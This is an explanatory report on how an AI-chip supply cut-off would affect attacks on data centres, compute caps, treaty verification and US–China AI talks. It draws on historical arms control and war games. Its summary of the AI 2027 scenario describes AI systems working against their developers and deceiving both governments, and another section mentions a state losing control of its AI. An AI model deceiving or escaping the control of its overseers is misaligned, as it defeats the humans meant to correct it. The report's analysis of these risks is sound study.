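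The law of armed conflict also limits attacks on data centres. Armed forces may not target purely civilian ones. RUSI explains that a site serving both civilian and military customers can be a lawful target, but an attacker often cannot tell who uses it, because cloud companies keep their customer lists private and move work between sites. The attacker must also weigh the military advantage against expected harm to civilians, including from interrupted services.

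A peacetime attack on a frontier lab would face a more basic legal obstacle, because the UN Charter generally allows states to use force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states could come to see a bid for superintelligence as an act of war. Wildeford and Delaney note that most people still regard AI training as normal and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. The events of 2026 suggest that such restraints weaken once a war has begun.

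Clusters in third countries may be more exposed to attack than those at home. An attack on an American company's data centre in the Gulf would destroy American-owned chips without striking American territory, so the attacker might expect a milder response.

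## Whether a shortage makes limits on frontier training easier to agree

Rival governments could agree to limit what they train on their clusters instead of threatening each other's. Most proposals would cap the compute used to train any single model but let everyone keep running the models they already have. A shortage like the one in 2026 probably does little to help such an agreement, because chip stocks are still growing and each side can hope to pull ahead. A long cut-off of chip supplies could help if it hit both sides and neither had caused it.

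### How a cut-off could help

Inspectors would find it easier to count a stock of chips that had stopped growing. Factories ship millions of AI chips a year, so any count soon goes out of date. After a supply cut-off, each government could declare its chips once, and inspectors could spend years checking the declaration. A government that wanted to build a secret cluster would have to take chips from the existing stock, and inspectors might notice that they were missing.

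Each side would also give up less by agreeing to a cap during a shortage. If a lab's stock of chips triples every year, its largest training run can grow 27-fold in three years, and a cap would forbid that growth. If the supply of chips were cut off, a country could still merge its labs' clusters, which would allow a one-time increase of perhaps two and a half times in its largest run, and it could improve its software. Both governments would have more to fear from sabotage, since neither could replace the chips it lost.

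A shortage might also make countries willing to accept stricter limits in exchange for chips. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to monitor countries' rules for frontier training. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that followed its safeguards could import the best chips. But if supply were cut off, there would be few chips to offer. Members could promise to share the remaining chips, as oil importers promised to share oil in 1974, but countries that waited for vaccines from COVAX would have reason to doubt that promise.

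### How it could get in the way

A freeze preserves whatever gap exists when it begins. Suppose country A has 100 units of compute and country B has 50. Under a cap proportional to their stocks, B would have to accept second place. If the cap instead let both train equally large models, A would have to give up the use of its lead.

Hidden chips would also matter more in a cut-off. Ten hidden units equal a tenth of A's stock at the start, and in a cut-off they would still equal a tenth two years later. If A's stock instead tripled every year, they would equal about 1 per cent of it by then, and A could overlook them.

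The crisis might well have begun with a hostile act, such as a blockade of Taiwan. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that a direct war between the United States and China would rule out even basic diplomacy, let alone talks about inspecting each other's data centres. Each side might also come to believe that more advanced AI would win the war. An earthquake would damage relations less, but it would probably interrupt chip supply for a shorter time.

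Both governments would expect supply to return. A country that expected its own new plants to open first would want the cap to expire when they opened, while its rival would want the cap to stay in place. Barnett also warns that governments that see a ban coming might stockpile chips beforehand and hide them from inspectors. A shortage gives them an acceptable excuse to begin stockpiling early.

### A payoff table for two states

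These arguments support opposite conclusions, and an example with invented numbers helps to compare them. Suppose two states have equal stocks of chips, and AI brings them a total of 100 points of wealth and military strength a year. If both keep to a cap on frontier training, each gets 50 points. If both train without limit, each still gets 50 but loses 20 to the risk of war, sabotage and accidents, leaving 30. If one state secretly breaks the cap while the other keeps to it, the first gets 70 and the second gets 20.

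| | B keeps to the cap | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to the cap | A 50, B 50 | A 20, B 70 |
| A breaks it | A 70, B 20 | A 30, B 30 |

If nobody could detect a secret training run, each state would do better by cheating, whatever the other did. But suppose there is some chance each year that cheating comes to light, after which the agreement collapses and both states train without limit. Suppose also that the agreement lapses when chip supplies return. A cheater gains 20 points this year but risks losing 20 points in every later year of the cut-off. The cap therefore holds if:

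yearly chance of detection × expected later years of cut-off ≥ gain from a year of cheating ÷ yearly loss if the agreement collapses

If the chance of detection is 40 per cent and the states expect the cut-off to last five years, including this one, the left side is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. The right side is 20 ÷ 20 = 1, so the cap holds. Each row of the next table changes one assumption.

| Change | Left side | Right side | Does the cap hold? |
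|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 1 | Yes |
| Chance of detection is 20 per cent | 0.8 | 1 | No |
| Expected length is three years | 0.8 | 1 | No |
| A secret cheater gets 90 points | 1.6 | 2 | No |
| Unlimited training costs each state 40 points | 1.6 | 0.5 | Yes |
| A has twice as many chips as B | 1.6 | 6 for A, 0.5 for B | No |

A cut-off would probably make both cheating more rewarding and a race more dangerous. If a cheater gets 90 points and each state loses 40 points in a race, the right side is 1 again and the cap holds. The result then depends mostly on detection and on how long the cut-off lasts.

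If cheating has a 40 per cent chance of detection, an agreement can hold only if the states expect the cut-off to last at least two and a half years beyond the current year. New fabs take two to four years to build, so the shortage could end too soon. The risk of cheating also grows as the end approaches. Once both governments know that new fabs will open next year, neither has much future cooperation to lose, and each has reason to cheat before the other does.

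An equal cap on training is unattractive to the country with more chips. If A had twice as many chips as B, it would get two-thirds of the benefits from unlimited training, or about 47 points after its losses. An equal cap would give it 50, so it would lose only about 3 points a year if the agreement collapsed. An agreement would hold if it let A train larger models than B and so split the benefits 60 to 40. If A had three times as many chips, it would want at least 67.5 points. B would still gain points from such a bargain, but its leaders would have to defend a treaty that made their country officially inferior.

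An agreement made during a shortage like that of 2026 would have the advantage of not having to end when supply returned. But inspectors would have to track far more chips, and a leading state whose chip stock was still growing faster than its rival's might prefer to keep racing over any split the rival would accept.

### The Manhattan Trap

The table is based on the assumption that a state gains by winning the race in secret. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that winning would probably leave the state worse off, if superintelligence is as decisive as supporters of a race believe.

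A rival might use force to stop the project because it would expect superintelligence to undermine its nuclear deterrent. Tight secrecy would not remove this danger, since a rival that could not steal the research would have more reason to use force. If the rival could steal it, the race would bring no lasting lead.

A state that survived this stage might lose control of its own AI system. AI would give one country a decisive advantage only if it improved too fast for other countries to keep up, and that speed would leave its developers very little time to learn how to control it. Even if they succeeded, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's courts and legislature, which in the United States might end the democracy that the project was meant to protect from a Chinese victory.

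Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. In their illustration, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. Verification could therefore be far from perfect and still give each state enough confidence to hold back.

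Leopold Aschenbrenner had argued the opposite six months earlier, in *Situational Awareness*. He thought governments worried enough about superintelligence to want a treaty would also see that falling a few months behind could leave them behind permanently. Each would be tempted to break out of the treaty and would expect the other to be tempted too, so the treaty would be unstable.

The disagreement is about the 2 points for racing alone. A government that trusted its engineers to control the system, and expected to finish before its rival could react, might score this at 12. It would then race even if it were sure the other side would hold back. Katzke and Futerman describe a similar calculation themselves. A government might see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that a rival would build one if it did not. If it considered those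 outcomes equally bad, it would build one.

Their argument works well against people who want to race because they think superintelligence would be decisive. It is less persuasive to leaders who are optimistic that superintelligence can be controlled. If AI advances gradually, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, there may be no decisive advantage to win, but governments would also have less reason to accept a cap.

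### How inspectors would check a cap

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, the arithmetic steps that chips perform. OpenAI used about 20 times that many to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Runs above 10²² would be monitored. Countries would move their AI chips into monitored data centres, except for very small groups of about 16 H100s. They would also restrict research that could make the limits useless, and would be prepared to disrupt a violator's project.

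*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, two of which would ban training only above 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit in the draft treaty. The paper divides the inspectors' work into tracking new chips, finding hidden ones and monitoring those in declared data centres.

Under a chip register, officials would record each new chip when a fab made it and follow it through packaging to a monitored data centre. This looks feasible because so few companies make advanced chips. Belfield notes that goods on the international control list for nuclear suppliers have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in chipmaking have only one to three. If chip supply were cut off, there would be almost no new chips to register.

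Unfortunately, this was already the easiest part. Barnett, like Koopmanschap and Barten, expects much more trouble with chips that companies have already sold. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. It matched only 15 per cent of the total to specific buildings, though it was looking only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the rest, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That would be the most a hidden stock could contain, though the figure isn't evidence that one exists.

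Inspectors would use satellite images, electricity records and informants to look for hidden sites. A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts of power and bulky cooling equipment that looks odd on a small building. In one test, an image-recognition program spotted every data centre above that size but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips could be mistaken for a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

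These small sites matter because the treaty's limit is low. The next table shows how long a hidden cluster would take to exceed each cap if its chips ran at 40 per cent of their maximum speed.

| Hidden H100s | How visible the site is | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Looks like an ordinary container | 10 months | 800 years |
| 1,000 | Easy to mistake for an ordinary building | 4 weeks | 80 years |
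| 10,000 | Usually visible, unless its owner conceals it | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal, but perhaps possible | 7 hours | 10 months |

Inspectors could enforce the looser cap much more reliably, because only a very large hidden cluster could exceed it in a reasonable time. But that cap would allow models trained with 50 times as much compute as GPT-4, which might defeat the purpose of the agreement.

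A cut-off would help inspectors a little, although it would not make chips that are already hidden any easier to find. Nobody could add new chips to a secret site, so inspectors would need to make only one thorough search. The hidden chips would also wear out. If a tenth failed every year, a stock of a million would shrink to about 590,000 in five years.

Inspectors also have to know what the declared chips are running, because companies use the same chips to train new models and to run old ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) treats this as a separate problem from locating the chips. Inspectors could install cameras and measure power use and network traffic. They could also require records of training runs, including copies of the model saved at intervals. They could then rerun a randomly chosen stretch of training to check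 that it led from one saved copy to the next. Belfield describes another test, in which an auditor sends mathematical challenges to random chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be in use for an undeclared run.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that most proposals for international controls depend on tools that do not yet exist in a form governments could rely on, such as compute meters built into chips. Baker and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They describe six largely independent verification methods, so a failure in one need not ruin the whole system. Some use features of the chips, while others use attached devices or human sources such as whistleblowers.

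A cut-off would make this monitoring harder. Barnett suggests building tamper-resistant location trackers into the next generation of AI chips, but those chips would not arrive in a cut-off. The draft treaty's fallback is to switch off any chips that inspectors cannot monitor well enough. Governments would resist that more strongly if they could not buy replacements.

Better software would also make a fixed cap less effective over time. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations to train at the start of a cut-off would need about 4 × 10²³ after five years, which is below the treaty's limit. The draft treaty therefore restricts research as well as chips. Governments would find the research restrictions especially hard to accept in a cut-off,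 because better software would be their main remaining source of progress.

### When inspection reveals too much

States may refuse inspection even when they mean to keep an agreement. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that monitoring has to reveal enough to assure a rival that a state is complying, but not so much that the rival could use the information against that state. Often no arrangement does both, so the states keep arming.

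One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. United Nations inspectors needed access to the security organisations that had hidden Iraq's weapons, but these organisations also protected Saddam Hussein. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on these organisations. Iraq could not prove that it had disarmed without showing its enemies how to attack its government.

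AI inspections could create the same problem. A complete register of clusters would help inspectors, but it would also give an attacker a list of targets. Inspectors who examined how a data centre used its chips might learn about a lab's trade secrets or an army's plans. This exposure would be most dangerous when chip supplies were cut off.

Katzke and Futerman think a treaty limited to superintelligence could avoid most of this danger. They draw on a 2023 paper by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, which found that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and when the technology is not widely used in the rest of the economy. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general meets neither condition. But they argue that a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres, which satellites can already see, and that governments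 could keep military work at other sites.

Such a separation is realistic when chips are plentiful. If the supply were cut off, governments would want to use the largest clusters for everything, including military work. Inspectors looking for forbidden training would then have to enter buildings where the armed forces also ran their systems.

Cryptography might eventually let a lab prove that it had obeyed the rules without revealing its model, but for now this takes far too much computing to be practical. Baker and colleagues roughly estimate that one such approach would multiply the computing required by 500,000. Barnett points instead to the START treaties on nuclear weapons, under which Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections despite deep distrust. The first of these treaties dates from 1991, when the Cold War was ending, so it is weaker evidence of what rivals would accept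 in the middle of a crisis.

### The naval treaty of 1922

Governments have capped unequal arsenals before. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan began an expensive race to build battleships. In November 1921, Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three countries scrap 66 ships they had built or planned. In February 1922, they signed a treaty with France and Italy that limited the total weight of each country's largest warships.

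| Country | Limit in tons | Share of the American limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100 per cent |
| Britain | 525,000 | 100 per cent |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60 per cent |
| France | 175,000 | 33 per cent |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33 per cent |

The treaty also limited each battleship to 35,000 tons and stopped most new construction for ten years. Japan's navy had wanted 70 per cent of the American total, but its government accepted 60, partly because the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's telegrams and knew Japan would settle for less. An unequal cap was therefore possible, but the stronger countries had to offer the weaker one something in return.

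Money was the main reason for the Washington Naval Treaty. In 1921 Japan was spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy, Britain had heavy war debts, and the US Congress did not want to pay for the ships already planned. All three countries had the shipyards to keep building, so limits saved them money. A cap on AI training during a chip cut-off would save governments much less, because they would not be able to buy the chips anyway. The treaty is a better comparison with the 2026 shortage, when American technology companies are spending heavily on chips and data centres. But those companies regard the spending as an investment and, unlike the governments of 1921, are not looking for a way to stop.

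The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty needed no inspectors, since battleships took years to build in well-known yards. It limited the size of individual cruisers but not their number, so navies competed to build more of them until another treaty set a cap in 1930. Some Japanese and Italian cruisers also exceeded the weight limit.

Japan increasingly resented the ratio and announced in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty. The limits expired two years later. Japan then started building the Yamato, a battleship of about 65,000 tons, hidden behind screens, and American intelligence badly underestimated its size. The cap had lasted about as long as all the main parties preferred it to a race, and concealment became serious once Japan no longer did.

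### The missile freeze of 1972

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an agreement even closer to a freeze on installed stocks. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build no new fixed launchers for long-range land-based missiles for five years and set ceilings for submarine missiles. This left the United States with 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union with about 1,600.

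The United States accepted the smaller number because it had more bombers and was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile. It had also stopped adding land-based launchers in 1967. Both countries' factories could have made more missiles, but there was little support in Congress for a new build-up during the Vietnam War. Many American politicians still disliked the inequality, and later in 1972 Congress asked that no future treaty set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union.

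Each side monitored the other by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately conceal launchers. This avoided most of the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, because each side could count the other's missile silos without seeing what was inside.

The agreement also did not limit warheads, because they were harder to count than launchers. Both countries fitted more warheads to the launchers they were allowed to keep, adding thousands during the 1970s. A freeze on chips would have the same weakness, since labs could keep improving the software that ran on them. A cap on training runs would cover more of what matters, but inspectors would have to look inside the data centre.

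### Where talks between the United States and China stand

American and Chinese officials are discussing AI, but not limits on compute. Biden administration officials met their Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the two governments agreed at a 2026 summit in Beijing to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Officials held the first of these talks in September 2026, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

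Later that month, President Trump and President Xi agreed in Washington to hold the dialogue regularly and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes the same terms from the Chinese side. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or how much each government would tell the other.

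The plans for the next round, in November, were modest. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed three subjects: how to classify AI risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to bring more countries into the discussion. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would also share methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

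When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent called this one of the trip's main achievements. He also said that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that holds this view is unlikely to offer a cap on training.

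Chip policy is meanwhile straining relations between the United States and China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington announced its new limits on the chips that Chinese companies can rent abroad. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect them to test the improvement in relations.

Barnett recommends that governments start by telling each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their systems have become. The public plans for the dialogue do not go that far. If a cut-off began in 2027, the two governments might have a working channel for incidents and some shared definitions of risk, but they would still have to negotiate a chip register and inspections from scratch. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to decide what happens to their tariff truce.

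## What war games and written scenarios show

No government has yet faced a cut-off of AI chips, so officials have no precedent to study. Researchers have run war games, in which people play governments or companies in an invented crisis, and forecasters have written detailed scenarios of how an AI race might unfold. Most of these games and scenarios cover either a blockade of Taiwan or a race to build advanced AI, although a chip cut-off could involve both.

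### Blockades of Taiwan

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran 26 games about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. *Lights Out?* (Cancian 2025) sets the scenario in 2028, when Xi Jinping wants to force a change in Taiwan's status. He considers a blockade because sanctions would work slowly and unreliably, and an invasion would be very dangerous.

The games simulated 20 weeks, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025). In the mildest blockade, China's coast guard stopped and searched ships, while the most severe included missile strikes on American and Japanese bases. The researchers also varied whether Japan defended Taiwan, how well Taiwan had protected its infrastructure and whether it had bought extra cargo ships for convoys.

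CSIS's *Lights Out?* concludes that China could do the most harm by targeting Taiwan's energy supply, and that any blockade would create pressure to escalate that both sides would struggle to contain. Taiwan News goes further, reporting that a blockade is likely to grow into a larger conflict in almost every scenario. CSIS's milder wording is easier to defend because the researchers decided how violent each blockade could be.

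The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) ran an exercise on how the energy shortage would affect the chip plants. If China cut off almost all of Taiwan's liquefied natural gas imports, FDD (2025) expects the island would lose half of its grid capacity. Its leaders would then have to choose between powering homes, schools and hospitals and powering industry, including TSMC. FDD expects they would gradually shut industry down.

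A chip cut-off could therefore begin with a Taiwanese decision about how to ration electricity, without an attack on any fab. But the choice may be less stark than FDD suggests. TSMC uses a little under a tenth of Taiwan's electricity. Suppose that homes and services normally use 45 of every 100 units, TSMC uses 9 and other industry uses 46. If only 50 units were left, Taiwan could keep TSMC at full power by closing all other industry and cutting homes and services to 41. TSMC's local suppliers would also need some of that power, though. Washington might press Taipei to keep the fabs running while Taiwanese voters had blackouts.

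A twenty-week scenario is long enough for Taiwan to run out of natural gas, since the island stores less than two weeks' supply, but too short to test most of the effects of a long chip cut-off on an AI race. These include whether governments would merge AI labs and whether a cap on training would last.

### Races to build advanced AI

In the game Intelligence Rising, teams act as the American and Chinese governments and as AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Each round, they choose policies and research priorities, and facilitators work out the consequences. The designers drew lessons from 43 games over about four years. Players repeatedly reached international agreements but often had trouble making them last. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

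These lessons come from the facilitators' experience, so they are better evidence of recurring patterns than of how often players nationalised labs or fought over Taiwan. The choice of teams also affects the game, because South Korea, which supplies memory, and the Netherlands, which supplies chipmaking machines, are not among the main players. A facilitator can decide what such countries do, but nobody has the job of protecting their interests.

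RAND's Day After games are shorter, at two hours per session. Girven, a member of the RAND team, reports that the team ran 52 sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios about AGI. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. The sessions totaled more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to 13 or 14 players per session. RAND has since run hundreds of these simulations, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

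*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes scenarios that each combine an immediate crisis with a sign that AI is about to transform the world. A facilitator acts as the National Security Advisor and leads the discussion. In another report in the series, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) summarise four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which players formed a mock committee of senior American officials and recommended a response.

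This format is good for finding gaps in American plans because it makes people choose a response quickly. It is less suited to studying escalation because, after the players decide what Washington should do, a two-hour meeting leaves little time for a rival to respond and for Washington to respond in turn.

### The AI 2027 scenario

The best-known written scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander is a blogger who rewrote the team's material as a story. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The scenario features a fictional leading American lab, OpenBrain, and a fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent.

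The story has two endings. In one, a committee of officials and company leaders votes 6–4 to slow down after finding signs that OpenBrain's AI is working against its developers. The table covers the other ending, in which the race continues.

| Date in the story | What happens | Does it depend on scarce chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | China, with about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute, nationalises its AI research and builds a huge data centre beside a nuclear power station | Yes: pooling makes up for chips China cannot buy |
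| February 2027 | China steals OpenBrain's latest model, and American cyberattacks on DeepCent fail | Partly: China also lags in algorithms |
| August 2027 | Washington plans for a transfer of other American companies' data centres to OpenBrain and for strikes on Chinese data centres | Yes for the transfer, partly for the strikes |
| Late 2027 | China offers large concessions for a pause, and the President refuses | Partly: a lack of compute keeps China behind |
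| 2029 | The two countries agree to replace their AI systems with a shared one | No: the AI systems arrange the deal and deceive both governments |

In the scenario, China pools its compute at a new site. American cyberattacks fail because China has disconnected the site from outside networks, but concentrating compute there exposes it to missiles. By August 2027, the site holds more than half of China's compute, and the Pentagon is planning how to bomb Chinese data centres. Chinese officials have meanwhile discussed blockading or invading Taiwan, which still supplies more than 80 per cent of American AI chips.

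In the scenario *AI 2027*, Washington plans to use the Defense Production Act to transfer compute from American data centres to OpenBrain, a fictional AI company. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 per cent, the same two-and-a-half-fold gain as in the earlier example of three labs merging. However, the Act no longer allows requisition.

In *AI 2027*, the United States and China both keep adding chips, and neither has its supply cut off. Chips are still scarce because OpenBrain, the leading US company, could use more for research than it has, and because export controls limit what China can buy. By September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of an AI researcher, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. They speed up progress in algorithms only about 50-fold because they lack compute for experiments. If new chips stopped arriving then, OpenBrain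 would have an even stronger reason to want its competitors' data centres. DeepCent, its Chinese rival, would have half as much compute as OpenBrain and no way to buy more.

Events in 2026 have matched some parts of the scenario better than others. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander expected Washington to treat AI companies more like defence contractors without fully nationalising them, which is close to what has happened. But in the scenario OpenBrain tries to keep good relations with the White House, whereas Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and sued. The scenario's Chinese government also sends more than 80 per cent of new chips to its central site, while the real Chinese government held back many of the H200s that Washington had approved. This suggests that Beijing considers compute less urgent than the authors assumed.

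Most of the authors' published revisions concern dates. They now stress that, when they published the scenario, 2027 was only their most likely year for AGI and their median forecasts were somewhat later. In July 2025, they pushed back their median date for an AI that can do any coding task as well as a lab's best engineer by a year and a half. They have since moved their forecasts earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier. In a November 2026 update, all the authors expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slowed down.

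If the forecasters are right about these dates, AI would progress fastest while American labs still depended on Taiwan's fabs. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect that dependence to last until at least 2030.

In July 2026, the same team published another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes it as a wish list rather than a prediction, so it is evidence of what the team wants governments to do.

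### Stories about losing Taiwan's fabs

At least one amateur scenario includes a cut-off. In *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, a post on an internet forum, China invades Taiwan in late 2026 and TSMC's engineers destroy their own plant to keep it out of Chinese hands. The silicon shield fails and the United States stays out of the war, partly because US imports from Taiwan have fallen so low that many politicians no longer care much about the island.

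In this story, the loss of the plant ends a Chinese plan to overtake the United States in compute. That outcome depends on the assumption that China could have used the fabs. If Chinese leaders already expected them to be useless after an invasion, destroying the fabs would set China back much less, and American labs would lose the most.

Another forum post, *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, considers how access to chips might become part of a peace settlement. China could blockade Taiwan or seize some outlying islands, then demand looser export controls or access to TSMC's or ASML's technology. An American government that did not expect AGI soon might consider this a minor concession, or even welcome a larger market for its companies.

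Such a deal might be easy to sign but hard to keep. If American leaders later decided that AI was decisive, they would regret having strengthened China and might restore the controls. Chinese leaders could foresee this and demand chips or machines immediately. The post also suggests that leaders might recognise the importance of AI during the conflict, which would raise the stakes after both sides had mobilised.

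### What a game can and cannot show

These exercises are most useful for finding options and consequences that planners might miss. FDD's exercise shows how a decision in Taipei could turn a gas shortage into a chip shortage. *AI 2027* shows how a government might gather its chips in one place to protect them and so make them a better target. Games can also reveal misunderstandings if the organisers ask each team afterwards what it thought the others were doing. For example, a team that merged its labs just to catch up might learn that its rival mistook the merger for a bid for superintelligence.

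War games cannot show how likely these outcomes are, because the designers choose the starting conditions. Suppose games that start with a mild blockade end in war one time in five, and games that start with a severe one end in war four times in five. Researchers who ran 20 mild games and 6 severe ones would expect about 9 wars. With 6 mild games and 20 severe ones, they would expect about 17, even though players responded to each type of blockade in the same way.

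A small set of games can also miss a common event. One that happens in half of all games would be absent from a set of four about 6 per cent of the time. A written scenario describes only one path, and a detailed one is less likely to come true than it seems. If each of five steps has a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has about a 17 per cent chance of happening.

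Designers can also build a race into a game without meaning to. If the rules let the first team to reach superintelligence dominate the others, players have reason to hurry and to sabotage each other. Players who accept Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will spread slowly might want to behave differently, but they would be at a disadvantage under these rules. Agreement between games and scenarios is also weaker evidence than it looks, because *AI 2027* was partly based on tabletop exercises.

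Organisers could reduce this problem by changing one rule at a time. They might run ten games in which new chips keep arriving and ten in which the supply stops, with similar players and the same starting stocks. If players merged their labs twice in the first set and eight times in the second, the cut-off probably caused the difference. The result would still not show how often real governments would merge their labs.

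### Players and real officials

Reid Pauly examined declassified American war games from the Cold War in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) and found that the officials and experts who played them were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Real leaders showed the same restraint during the Cold War, so the players do not seem to have been more reckless, even though they risked nothing by starting an imaginary war. This is somewhat reassuring about extreme choices, but there is no comparable taboo against attacking data centres.

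Games may be a poorer guide to how allies treat each other. A game with only an American and a Chinese government could not produce a dispute like the one between EU members over masks in 2020. Games with serving officials may come closer to real decisions. RAND ran an exercise on Taiwan's dominance in semiconductors with representatives from the executive and legislative branches of the US government.

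Leaders may ignore a war game even when its predictions are correct. In 1964, American officials played the Sigma war games about Vietnam, and the results suggested that bombing the North would not break its will to fight. The United States began a long bombing campaign there in March 1965.

In the summer of 1941, around the time of the American oil embargo, Japan held an exercise on what would happen if its own supplies were cut off. A mock cabinet of young officials and officers at the Total War Research Institute concluded that Japan might capture the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies but would lose the ships it needed to bring the oil home, and eventually the war. In August they presented their findings to the prime minister and to Hideki Tojo, the war minister. Tojo replied that real wars do not go according to plan. He became prime minister in October, and Japan attacked in December.
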